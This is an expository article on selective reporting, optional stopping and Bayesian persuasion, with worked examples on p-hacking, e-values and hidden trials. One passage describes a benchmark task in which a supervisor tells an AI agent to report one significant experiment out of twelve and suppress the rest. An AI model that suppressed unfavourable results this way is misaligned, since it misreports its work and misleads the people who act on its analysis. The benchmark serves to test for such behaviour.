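# Strategic experimentation, optional stopping and the selective reporting of true results

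## How a true report can mislead

Selective reporting means publishing some true results and withholding others. It is one of several ways that someone with a stake in a decision can influence what others believe without saying anything false. They can run more trials than they disclose, stop collecting data when the results look favourable, or try several analyses and keep the best. Economists model these strategies as games between a party who produces evidence and a party who acts on it, while statisticians treat them as a source of false findings. The subject matters most in drug regulation and academic publishing, and lately also in data analysis by AI agents, which can repeat a whole study at very little cost.

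### Twenty tests and one result

Suppose a company tests a treatment that does nothing. It compares treated and untreated patients on twenty separate outcomes, each at the usual 5% level, so each test has a one in twenty chance of coming out "significant" even though the treatment has no effect. The thirteenth test is significant, the other nineteen are not, and the company reports only the thirteenth.

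Rubin (2026) gives the arithmetic for this case in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. If the twenty tests are independent, the chance that they all show no effect is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. For k independent tests at significance level a, that chance is 1 − (1 − a)^k.

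The figure depends on what counts as a success. A company has no use for a significant result showing that its drug does harm, so *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, counts only errors in the drug's favour. If the drug has no effect, each test has a 2.5% chance of such an error, and the chance of at least one is about 5% with two outcomes, 7% with three and 22% with ten. The same calculation gives about 40% for twenty. The increase may be smaller when outcomes are correlated, because their tests tend to succeed or fail together and so give fewer separate chances of a false positive.

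In the economic models, the company is the sender, the party that produces evidence and wants a particular decision. The receiver reads the evidence and decides. The result on outcome thirteen is verifiable, meaning that the sender could have withheld it but not faked it. The other nineteen tests are hidden trials, because the receiver learns of them only if the sender mentions them.

The assumption that the sender does not forge results fits the usual pattern of misconduct. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) observe that falsifying results is less common than hiding or delaying them and typically draws harsher penalties. They cite Merck, which delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK, which according to legal filings concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts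 in teenagers.

A sender can select at several points. The sender can look at data as they come in and decide whether to go on, which is called optional stopping. Once several trials are complete, the sender can choose which to show. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI agents, includes a task in which a supervisor tells the agent to report the one significant experiment out of twelve and suppress the rest. The sender can also pick observations within a single trial, for instance by keeping only the patients who did well. Even after the data are fixed, the sender can choose the analysis by dropping outliers, adding a control variable or switching to another outcome. Researchers call both this search among analyses and optional stopping p-hacking when the aim is a significant result.

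These choices leave different traces, so they need different safeguards. A public trial register can expose a trial that went unreported, but it does little about a sender who ran one registered trial and analysed it forty ways. For that problem, *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted data analysis, proposes an auditable record of every analysis the researcher ran and of the rule for choosing among them.

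### What one result is worth

How much a result should change a receiver's belief in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker 2005) gives the rule in this form, with the odds after a study equal to the odds before it multiplied by the study's likelihood ratio.

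Suppose a receiver thinks a treatment has a 0.3 probability of working and will adopt it if that probability reaches 0.5. A trial gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether or not the treatment works. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, and a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5, so one favourable trial is just enough for the receiver to adopt the treatment.

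The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. If p = 0.03, such data would turn up three times in a hundred under those conditions. The false-positive rate, or Type I error rate, is the share of tests that come out significant when there is no effect, conventionally 5%. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists, and researchers often design studies for 80% power. Dividing power by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a significant result from one unbiased study, which is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for these values. A receiver who gave the effect a probability of 0.3 before seeing the result should then raise it to about 0.87.

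That ratio applies to a reader who knows only that the p-value fell below 0.05. A reader who sees that it was exactly 0.05 has much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of around 3, according to *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*.

People also confuse the false-positive rate with the share of positive results that are false. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. Tests with 80% power detect 80 of the true hypotheses, and 5% of the 900 false ones, or 45, also come out significant. So 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are false, even though the false-positive rate is 5% and every researcher reported everything.

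Selection adds to this. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value assumes, among other things, that nobody chose the result for presentation because of its size. That assumption fails in the example of the twenty tests. Suppose an effective treatment would pass each test with 80% probability, independently of the others, and the receiver again starts with a belief of 0.3 that the treatment works. If she thinks the company ran one test, her belief rises to 0.87. If she knows that it ran twenty and would have reported any success, her belief rises only to 0.40, because the report was nearly certain if the treatment works and 64% likely if it does not, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. If she saw all twenty results, she would conclude that the treatment is useless, since an effective one would have passed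 about sixteen tests.

Rubin disputes part of the standard account. He argues that an error rate belongs to the claim a researcher reports. The company reported a claim about outcome thirteen, which it tested once, so the error rate for that claim is still 5%. The 64% applies to the joint claim that the treatment affects at least one of the twenty outcomes, which the company never made. Rubin is right about the single test, and his point matters in practice when the twenty hypotheses are unrelated, because nineteen failures are then no reason to doubt the one success. But a receiver deciding whether to adopt a treatment usually takes the outcomes as evidence on one shared question, whether the treatment works, so she needs the nineteen missing results too. Rubin himself allows that leaving out null results may bias the substantive conclusions people draw.

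### The prosecutor and the limit on persuasion

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender who hides nothing can still gain a lot by influencing a receiver who understands all this.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and the judge wants the correct verdict. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if she puts that probability at 0.5 or above. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full outcome. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

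The prosecutor can double that. His best investigation returns a finding of "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. If thirty of a hundred defendants are guilty and seventy are innocent, the investigation finds all thirty guilty defendants and thirty innocent ones "guilty". Exactly half of these sixty people are guilty, and the judge convicts them all. She acquits the other forty, who are all innocent. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describe the method as pooling, in which the prosecutor mixes in as many innocent defendants as he can while the judge still wants to convict.

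The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and each of her verdicts is the best she can give on the evidence. Yet she is right about only seventy defendants in a hundred, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

Sixty is also the most convictions that any investigation can produce. Thirty of the hundred defendants are guilty however the prosecutor groups them, and the judge convicts a group only if at least half of its members are guilty, so she can convict at most sixty people. Because the number of guilty defendants is fixed, the judge's possible beliefs after the investigation, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior of 0.3. Here she ends at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. An investigation that sometimes makes her more confident of guilt must therefore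 make her less confident at other times.

The prosecutor's commitment payoff is 0.6, the most a sender can expect when he can commit in advance to an experiment and to showing its outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with a rational receiver gives the sender a larger gain from persuasion. An ordinary trial that is right 70% of the time, run once in public, comes out favourable with a probability of only 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

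Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that the possible results of the game stay the same even if the sender may withhold the outcome, so long as whatever he does disclose is verifiable and the receiver knows which experiment he ran. A judge who knows that the prosecutor ordered a DNA test, and hears nothing more about it, can guess how it came out. Withholding the result can mislead her when she does not know that there was a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow give drug trials as a case where commitment is realistic, because companies must register the design before enrolling patients. Dai and colleagues answer that companies can run further trials after approval without registering them in advance, and that doctors who suspect this will discount what companies tell them.

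### Naive and sceptical receivers

Whether a true report misleads the receiver depends on what she assumes about trials she cannot see. Dai and colleagues define the naive belief as the one she would hold if she thought the disclosed results were the only results. A naive receiver acts on that belief, while a sceptical receiver considers what the sender would have shown her if the trials had gone differently.

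The sender could run the earlier trial, which is right 70% of the time, twice in private and report one favourable result if there is one. At least one trial comes out favourable 91% of the time if the treatment works and 51% of the time if it does not, or 63% of the time overall. A naive receiver moves to 0.5 on seeing the report and adopts the treatment, so two hidden trials persuade her more often than the best possible experiment could persuade a receiver who knew the procedure. With five hidden trials, the figure rises from 63% to 88%. The averaging rule still holds for anyone who reasons correctly about the procedure, but not for her, because she has the procedure wrong. If the sender runs two trials and reports a single unfavourable result when both are unfavourable, her beliefs average 0.37 instead of 0.3.

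A sceptical receiver who knows about the two trials and sees one favourable result compares the 91% and 51% chances of at least one such result in two trials. She arrives at a probability of 0.43 and declines. If she knows there were twenty hidden trials, a single favourable result leaves her probability at almost exactly 0.3, because the sender was almost certain to have one either way.

Scepticism can also lead to mistakes. The receiver can seldom count the hidden trials, so she has to guess how many there were. If she guesses high, she will turn away a sender who ran one trial and reported it honestly, because that report looks the same as one from a sender who ran twenty and reported only one.

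### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can work out what a sender and receiver would do under stated assumptions, and the results are sometimes unexpected. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a sender whose research effort is unobserved. He does more research than he would if it were observed, discloses all of it, and ends up worse off. Controlled experiments can test whether real receivers are sceptical enough to produce that outcome, because the experimenter sees every draw, including those the sender kept back. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), for example, studies how people select samples strategically. However, such experiments have artificial settings and modest stakes.

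Publication records omit withheld results, so researchers look for signs of selection in the published ones, such as the distribution of t-statistics (an effect estimate divided by its standard error). *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) constructs an example in which a third of the reported results come from effects that truly run in the opposite direction, yet the distribution is exactly what it would be if every effect were positive and every report honest. Researchers can use published t-statistics to find the minimum share of studies affected by selection, but not the maximum damage it could have done.

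Replication gets around the missing results by producing a new result that the original sender could not have selected, but a single replication is still a noisy check. Greenland and colleagues point out that two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power, will both reach significance at best 64% of the time. In 32% of cases, one will succeed and the other fail, even without selective reporting. A failed replication at that power should lower a reader's odds by a factor of nearly five. For the receiver who took the company's one reported test at face value, the probability that the treatment works falls from 0.87 to 0.59. This is still above her threshold for adoption, so she would adopt a treatment that does nothing. For the receiver who had allowed for twenty tests, the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.12.

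## Models in which every result is public: when to stop collecting

A sender who must publish every result can still choose when to stop experimenting. *Too much information?* (2008), a news report on this line of research, gives the example of a drug company that has to make all its studies public. If the early trials show no short-term side effects, the company can release the drug without running follow-up trials. The receiver then knows everything the company knows, but she lacks the evidence that follow-up trials would have provided.

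### Stopping when one ahead

In the running example, with a prior of 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 and trials that are right 70% of the time, one favourable result is just enough for the receiver to adopt. An unfavourable result cancels a favourable one, so the receiver adopts as soon as favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones.

The sender's best plan is to run trials in public until favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by one, and then stop. With a single trial he succeeds with probability 0.42. A limit of two trials is no better, because a favourable result after an unfavourable one only makes the counts equal. With a limit of three, he also succeeds when the first result is unfavourable and the next two are favourable. His probability of success is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.847 if the treatment works and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.363 if it is useless. Weighting these by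 the prior gives an overall probability of 0.508, which rises to 0.545 with a limit of five trials and 0.583 with a limit of eleven.

With no limit, a treatment that works is certain to get one ahead eventually. Let h be the chance that a useless one ever does. It gets ahead at once with probability 0.3. Otherwise it falls one behind and must then make a net gain of one twice, which happens with probability h², so h = 0.3 + 0.7h². The solutions are 1 and 3/7, and h is 3/7 because a useless treatment tends to fall further behind. Since the treatment works with probability 0.3 and is useless with probability 0.7, the sender's overall chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

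The prosecutor achieved exactly this with the best single investigation he could design. The receiver makes the same errors. She adopts every treatment that works and 3/7 of those that do not, and she is right only 70% of the time.

### Why the sender does not need to commit

Brocas and Carrillo analysed this kind of influence in general in *A Theory of Influence* (2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007). In their model, a "leader" can generate free signals one at a time, both parties see each signal, and the leader decides when to stop. Suppose the shared belief starts at p and he stops when it reaches either a lower value L or an upper value H. Because beliefs must average to the prior, the chance that the belief reaches H first is (p − L)/(H − L). The leader sets H at the receiver's threshold and lets L fall towards zero, which raises his chance of success towards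 p/H, or 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in the running example.

Because every result is public, the sender knows no more than the receiver. She therefore cannot infer anything from his decision to stop, whereas she could if he withheld a result.

The leader's advantage depends on the receiver having a threshold for acting. If a doctor instead prescribed a drug in proportion to her confidence in it, the company could not change how much she prescribed on average, because it could not change her average belief.

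When the receiver has a middle option, the leader may also want to stop before more bad news arrives. Imagine a hiring committee that gives a candidate a permanent post if it puts the chance that she is good at 2/3 or more, a temporary post between 1/3 and 2/3, and nothing below 1/3. The chair wants to hire her regardless. By Brocas and Carrillo's formula, if a temporary post is worth more than half as much to him as a permanent one, he calls the vote as soon as the committee's belief reaches either 1/3 or 2/3. If it is worth less than half, he lets the discussion continue even when the belief falls to 1/3, and risks her getting no post.

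In *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2019), a sender pays for research that produces a continuous, noisy stream of public data, and he may apply for approval once. As the cost of research and his impatience shrink towards zero, his expected payoff approaches what he would get by committing to an investigation in advance, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did. He follows the same plan without having to commit to it. Stopping below the approval threshold would get him nothing, so another free observation cannot hurt him. He stops once he reaches the threshold because he can then get approval, and more data could only put it at risk.

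Morris and Strack (2019) go further in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, which studies Abraham Wald's 1945 problem of when to stop collecting data that arrive at a cost. If the world has only two possible states and the data arrive as a continuous noisy stream, every distribution of final beliefs that averages to the prior results from some stopping rule. Stopping rules can therefore reproduce every static experiment, including the sender's favourite, except that no finite amount of noisy data makes anyone certain. When the prosecutor's investigation cleared a defendant, the judge knew that he was innocent. A sender who only chooses when to stop can get as close to that as he likes but cannot make the judge certain.

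### What keeps the sender below 60%

A sender who pays for trials has to give up at some point. The table shows what happens in the running example if he stops when he is either one ahead or a given number behind.

| Gives up when behind by | Receiver's belief at that point | Chance of adoption | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.420 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.532 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.572 | 3 |
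| 4 | 0.014 | 0.588 | 4 |

Suppose each trial costs him 5% of what adoption is worth. If he continues until he is two behind instead of one, he runs one more trial on average and raises the chance of adoption by 11 percentage points, which is worth the cost. Continuing until he is three behind adds only 4 points, which is not. He therefore stops when he is two behind, and the receiver adopts 53% of the time.

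Morris and Strack give a general formula for these costs. At belief q, the expected log-odds in favour of whichever state is true are

L(q) = q log(q/(1 − q)) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/q).

When each unit of data costs the same, the expected cost of a stopping rule is proportional to the average of L over the final beliefs, minus L at the prior, however the sender reaches those beliefs. Morris and Strack prove this for continuous data, but the same calculation reproduces the last column of the table, since each trial adds 0.4 × log(7/3), or about 0.34, to L on average. As q approaches 0, L grows without limit, so the last few percentage points of persuasion require a very large amount of data. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) extends the result to people who can also buy other kinds of signal, provided that each costs more than getting the same information from the kind Morris and Strack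 study.

Impatience lowers the sender's payoff even when trials are free. Suppose each trial takes a month and each month's delay reduces the value of adoption to him by 10%. He still keeps running trials until he is one ahead, and he still succeeds 60% of the time, but his expected payoff is only 0.48 of the value of immediate adoption.

A sender who controls when to stop does better with many small studies than with a few decisive ones, because a decisive result can raise the receiver's belief further than he needs. The 70% trials avoid this, since one net success takes her to exactly 0.5. With trials that are right 80% of the time, one success takes her to 0.63. A useless treatment then gets one success ahead only a quarter of the time, and his overall chance of persuading her falls to 0.475. Trials that are right only 51% of the time would raise it to 0.59, although he would have to get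 22 successes ahead. Brocas and Carrillo find that the accuracy of the signals makes no difference to the leader's success, but they assume that beliefs can land exactly on the threshold, and they acknowledge that this is a good approximation only when each signal is weak.

The equivalence can also fail when there are more than two possible states. If a drug could have any of four effect sizes, it takes three numbers to describe a belief about it. But in Morris and Strack's model the data affect beliefs only through two numbers, the running total and the time elapsed, so no stopping rule can reach some combinations of beliefs.

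### What the receiver can do about it

A receiver who can investigate for herself is harder to persuade. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and learning the truth costs 0.2. At a belief of 0.5 she would investigate, since that leaves her with 0.8 rather than 0.5. She will adopt without checking only if the sender raises her belief to 0.8, which he can do at most 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the time, even with free and finely graded evidence. Brocas and Carrillo show that in equilibrium she never investigates, because the sender always provides enough evidence to make it unnecessary. Competing sources have a similar effect. According to USC, where both economists worked, the published paper finds that competition makes media outlets release more information and sometimes eliminates this kind of influence. *Collective Sampling* (2023) analyses decisions about when to stop that are shared by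 several parties with different interests.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three regimes and link them to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to go to market, and doctors had to judge the drug on the evidence available by then. A 1938 law led to a system in which the FDA could ask for more data, and after 1962 the agency could set standards before the research began.

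If research is free and nobody is impatient, a regulator who can commit to a standard should demand near-certainty, and the sender will supply it. If research is costly, a strict standard can deter the sender from doing any. Suppose each trial in the running example costs 5% of the value of adoption. A receiver who commits to adopting at 0.7 rather than 0.5 makes the right decision 84% of the time instead of 70%, because the sender must now get two ahead but still finds it worth trying, and still gives up at two behind. If she requires him to get six ahead, he never runs a trial, and she is right only 70% of the time. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator who can commit therefore sets a lower standard than one who can only keep asking for more data, and both sides gain. When research is expensive enough, they find that society is better off if the company decides when to apply and the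 evaluator must accept or reject immediately, because stricter systems make companies abandon too many good drugs.

### Repeated looks and the 5% error rate

A researcher who tests the data after every batch of patients, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, gives a useless treatment several chances to look effective. In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly the false positives build up. For normally distributed data and equally spaced looks, the false-positive rate rises from the nominal 5% to about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 25% with twenty. McPherson's figure for ten looks is nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated two-group studies with 100 looks each, and 37.6% of them produced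 a false positive.

These rates rise more slowly than they would if each test were a separate experiment, because each test reuses the data from the one before. Ten separate experiments would give a rate of 40%. But a researcher who can keep adding data and testing forever is certain to get p < 0.05 eventually, even if the treatment does nothing.

The traditional remedy is to plan the looks in advance and make each test stricter. McPherson calculated that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each brings the overall error rate back to 5%. Anscombe (1963) noted in *Sequential Medical Trials* that Armitage made controlling the probabilities of both false positives and missed effects a primary requirement.

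### Why a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

Suppose the receiver sees one unfavourable result followed by two favourable ones. This sequence has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 if it does not, a ratio of 7/3. The sender may have planned three trials, or stopped because he had just got ahead. Either way, his decision to stop depended only on results that the receiver can also see. Given those results, he was equally likely to stop whether or not the treatment works, so the decision cancels out of the ratio and her belief is 0.5 under either stopping rule.

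That belief is also accurate. When senders stop once they are one result ahead, exactly half of the treatments she adopts are effective, just as half of the defendants the judge convicted were guilty.

Yet the stopping rule also raises the error rate, which is the share of useless treatments that she adopts, from 30% with a single trial to 43%. This doesn't make her Bayesian calculation wrong, because that calculation is about a different quantity, the share of adopted treatments that work.

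### Ville's inequality

A useless treatment is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually but has only a 3/7 chance of ever persuading the receiver, because a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence in a larger study. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment, and the treatment would raise that to 70% if it worked. Nine recoveries out of ten give a p-value of about 0.02 and are twelve times as probable if the treatment works as if it doesn't. If 532 patients out of 1,000 recover, the p-value is still below 0.05, but that result is vastly more probable if the treatment does nothing. A researcher waiting for p < 0.05 would stop and claim success, while a receiver weighing the two hypotheses would reject the treatment.

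If a treatment is useless, the likelihood ratio in its favour has at most a 1/b chance of ever reaching b, however long the researcher collects data and whatever rule she uses to stop. This is Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. To see why it holds, treat the ratio as a gambler's money, starting at 1. Suppose each trial multiplies the money by 7/3 with probability 0.3 and by 3/7 with probability 0.7. The average multiplier is 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes fair bets and quits on reaching b has no more than 1 on average. If he reached b more than a fraction 1/b of the time, those wins alone would bring his average above 1.

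The receiver starts with odds of 3/7 and adopts at odds of 1, so the sender needs a likelihood ratio of 7/3. By Ville's inequality, a useless treatment reaches that ratio at most 3/7 of the time. If the sender can keep collecting data without limit, it does so exactly 3/7 of the time. The prosecutor convicted innocent defendants at the same rate, so the limit on persuasion is the same as the limit on false positives.

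de la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, explain when the true chance falls short of the bound. They prove that

1 = b × (chance of reaching b) + overshoot + decrease + remainder.

The overshoot is the average amount by which the gambler passes b, counting zero if he never reaches it. The decrease is his average loss from bets that are worse than fair. The remainder is the average amount of money he has at the deadline, counting zero if he has already reached b. All three are zero in the running example without a deadline. If the sender can run only three trials, the remainder is 0.153, which is also the chance that a treatment that works has not got ahead by then. If each trial is right 80% of the time, the overshoot is 0.417. The deadlines and coarse signals that hold the sender below 60% therefore also leave slack in Ville's inequality.

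### E-values and tests that allow any stopping rule

Ville's inequality lets a researcher control false positives without fixing the number of looks at the data in advance. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, and *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the likelihood ratio as the simplest case. The researcher multiplies the e-values from successive observations and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 20. By the inequality, the chance of ever rejecting a true null hypothesis this way is at most 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because the guarantee holds whenever the researcher stops.

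In the running example, each favourable trial has an e-value of 7/3 and each unfavourable one an e-value of 3/7. When favourable trials outnumber unfavourable ones by three, the product of the e-values is 12.7, which is not enough. A lead of four gives 29.6, which is enough. The probability that a useless treatment ever gets four ahead is (3/7)^4, or 3.4%. A treatment that works always gets four ahead eventually, after ten trials on average. If the receiver adopted a treatment only once it was four ahead, the most the sender could achieve would fall from 60% to 32%, and nearly all of the treatments she adopted would work.

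The guarantee reduces power somewhat. The e-value procedure that Patra and Jha tried in their simulation with 100 looks gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, although it allows 5%. In an example from de la Peña and colleagues, a test has up to 150 observations to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 50%. With a threshold of 20, it detects the higher rate 64% of the time and gives a false alarm 3% of the time. Lowering the threshold to about 13.2 uses the full 5% and raises the detection rate to 71%, but a researcher who continues past 150 observations loses the guarantee. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) also warns that a badly chosen boundary can leave a valid procedure with no power.

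### Objections to the Bayesian claim

Stopping rules are irrelevant only if the receiver has the right model of the trials. Suppose the staff who assess patients are biased towards the treatment, so that a useless one gets a favourable result 50% of the time instead of 30%, and the receiver does not know this. After one favourable trial she believes 0.5 when the correct figure is 0.375. If the sender stops when he is one ahead, her error is larger, because every useless treatment eventually gets there. The evidence is then uninformative, and the correct figure is 0.3, the same as before any trials. E-values would not protect her, because the likelihood ratio would now grow by 38% per trial on average under the null hypothesis, and the bet would no longer be fair.

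If only 10% of treatments work but her prior is still 0.3, only 21% of the treatments she adopts are effective, whether the sender ran one trial or stopped when ahead. But she adopts 49% of treatments under the stopping rule and 34% after a single trial, so she adopts more ineffective treatments under the stopping rule. An e-value test still keeps its 5% limit, because the limit does not depend on how many treatments work.

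Most real analyses also lack the two sharply defined hypotheses of the running example. A Bayesian then usually averages over a range of possible effect sizes to get a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two models predicted the data. Patra and Jha conclude that Bayes factors are unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions. A regulator has a further reason to care about the error rate. If companies can choose which drugs to test, a rule that approves 43% of useless drugs gives them a reason to test more useless drugs, and her prior will no longer be right.

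Both the Bayesian calculation and the e-value test also need the full record. Anyone who multiplies only the favourable results will get a product above 20 after four of them, whatever the treatment does. Henry and Ottaviani point out that the results need not be public as they arrive if the sender can disclose them verifiably and the evaluator can see how long the research lasted, because she can then tell when results are missing.

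## Models in which trials are hidden: the cost of proving honesty

A sender who runs his trials in private can choose when to stop, as he could in public, and he can also leave out the failures.

### What hiding does to one favourable result

Suppose the sender in the running example runs K trials in private and shows the receiver one favourable result whenever he has one. A treatment that works produces at least one with probability 1 − 0.3^K, and a useless treatment does so with probability 1 − 0.7^K. If she knows K, Bayes' rule gives her these beliefs:

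| Hidden trials (K) | Chance that he has a favourable result | Her belief if he shows it | Her belief if he shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.31 | below 0.001 |

She adopts only in the first row, where her belief reaches 0.5. As the number of trials grows, showing nothing becomes almost a confession.

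A sender with ten trials does better to show every success. If seven trials succeeded and he shows all seven, a receiver who knows there were ten will assume the other three failed. Her belief is then 0.93, because successes outnumber failures by four.

### Why the sender does more research and gains nothing

Henry asks how much research a sender does when nobody else can see the amount. In the model, the sender decides at the outset how much to spend and cannot change this as the results come in. He may then show any selection of the results.

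The receiver cannot see how much research the sender did, but she knows what research costs and what he stands to gain, so she can work out how much he would choose to do. She then treats every missing result as unfavourable. The sender therefore does better to show any favourable result, and hiding unfavourable ones gains him nothing, because she already assumes they are bad. Economists call this argument unravelling, and in Henry's equilibrium the sender discloses everything he found.

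When trials are hidden, the company also has to do the research because the doctor expects it to. Suppose she prescribes a drug in proportion to her confidence in it, and the company's payoff equals that confidence. If she can see the trials, the company runs none, because they cost money and leave her confidence at 0.3 on average.

Suppose instead that trials are private and she expects none, so silence leaves her belief at 0.3. The company could secretly run one trial, show the result if it is favourable and say nothing otherwise. The trial succeeds with probability 0.42 and raises her belief by 0.2, for an average gain of 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084. Running no trials is therefore stable only if a trial costs at least that much.

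Say the first trial costs 0.05 and each further one costs 0.12, perhaps because suitable patients are scarce. If the doctor expects exactly one trial, she takes silence to mean that it failed, and her belief falls to 0.155. A company that skipped the trial would therefore save 0.05 but lose 0.145. A planned second trial might make up for a failure in the first or add to a success, but it would gain the company only 0.114 on average, which is less than it costs. The company therefore runs one trial. The doctor's belief still averages 0.3, and the company has spent 0.05 to keep it there. This expense is the cost in Henry's subtitle, "The Cost of Proving Your Honesty".

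The trial lowers the average squared error of the doctor's belief from 0.21 to 0.18. If patients gain more from that improvement than the trial costs, secrecy makes society better off, because a law that made the company publish every trial would remove its reason to run one. This is why Henry finds that mandatory disclosure can reduce welfare. He finds disclosure rules more attractive in other cases, where the sender withholds evidence.

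Two other models, both described in Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2020), point to the same trade-off. In the first, by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), a seller can test his product once for free. If he must disclose the result, he does not test, and buyers believe him when he says he knows nothing. If disclosure is voluntary, he tests and reveals good results, so buyers learn the quality whether the result is good or bad. The second, by Dahm and colleagues (2009), combines a compulsory trial register with a voluntary database of results. This combination can produce full transparency, but it weakens the company's incentive to run the trial.

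Unravelling requires the receiver to know how many results are missing. In Henry's model she can work this out because the sender fixes the amount of research in advance. In the doctor's example, a second trial was not worth planning at a cost of 0.12. But suppose the company can decide whether to run it after seeing the first trial fail. The second trial would succeed with probability 0.36 and, if it did, raise the doctor's belief from 0.155 to 0.5. The average gain of 0.125 exceeds the cost, so the company would run the trial, and a doctor who saw one favourable result could no longer tell whether a failure came before it.

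### Asking for more favourable results

Felgenhauer and Schulte's *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014) studies a sender who decides after each result whether to continue. Every trial has the same accuracy and cost. He can hide any result, he cannot prove that he did not run a trial, and the receiver can infer nothing from how long he took. The number of hidden failures depends on luck, so the receiver cannot deduce it. The paper shows that he can still persuade her if she asks for enough favourable results and the trials are accurate enough.

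Suppose each trial in the running example costs the sender 20% of what adoption is worth to him. If one favourable result were enough to secure adoption, he would never give up before getting one. Even if he were certain that the treatment was useless, he would expect to need 1/0.3, or about 3.3, further trials, which would cost 67% of the value of adoption. He would therefore always get a favourable result eventually, and she would learn nothing from it.

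If she asks for two successes, he runs a first trial. If it fails, he gives up, because he still needs two successes and now thinks the treatment probably does not work. If it succeeds, he keeps going until he has a second success, however many failures come in between. She therefore sees two successes exactly when the first trial succeeded. Her belief that the treatment works is then 0.5, and she adopts it.

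The second success carries no information, because he was certain to get it. But requiring it makes the whole search expensive enough that he abandons it after a bad start, and the evidence has value only because he is willing to quit.

If trials are cheaper, she has to ask for more successes. The smallest number that persuades her is four at a cost of 10% and eight at 5%. At 25% no number works, because he would keep running trials until he got one success, but would not start if she asked for two. Trials that were right 90% of the time would solve this, because he would quit after a single failure and one success would raise her belief to 0.79. When trials are free, he never quits and no number of successes can persuade her.

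Sometimes several standards are possible. Felgenhauer and Schulte give an example in which both states are equally likely, trials are right seven times in eight, and each trial costs roughly a quarter of the prize. If the receiver asks for one favourable result, the sender runs one trial, and she is right 87.5% of the time. If she asks for two, he persuades her 45% of the time instead of 50%, and she is right about 92% of the time. The sender prefers the lower standard, and in this example the receiver prefers the higher one.

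The receiver is not protected if she cannot ask for enough favourable results, for example because a journal limits an article's pages or an editor will read only so many robustness checks. If the sender can transmit at most N results, he cannot persuade her when a trial costs no more than (1 − p)/N of the prize, where p is the accuracy of a trial, because he would collect N favourable results even if he knew that the claim was false. In the running example, a sender whose trials cost 10% of the prize needs four favourable results, so he cannot persuade a receiver who has room for only three.

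The value of a piece of evidence therefore depends on who presents it. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a big firm with the same evidence, because the firm has more at stake and would have searched for longer. They also argue that restrictive scientific standards can be useful. If a journal accepts only certain methods, favourable results are harder to find and so are stronger evidence. But the same reasoning makes editors suspicious of new methods, even better ones.

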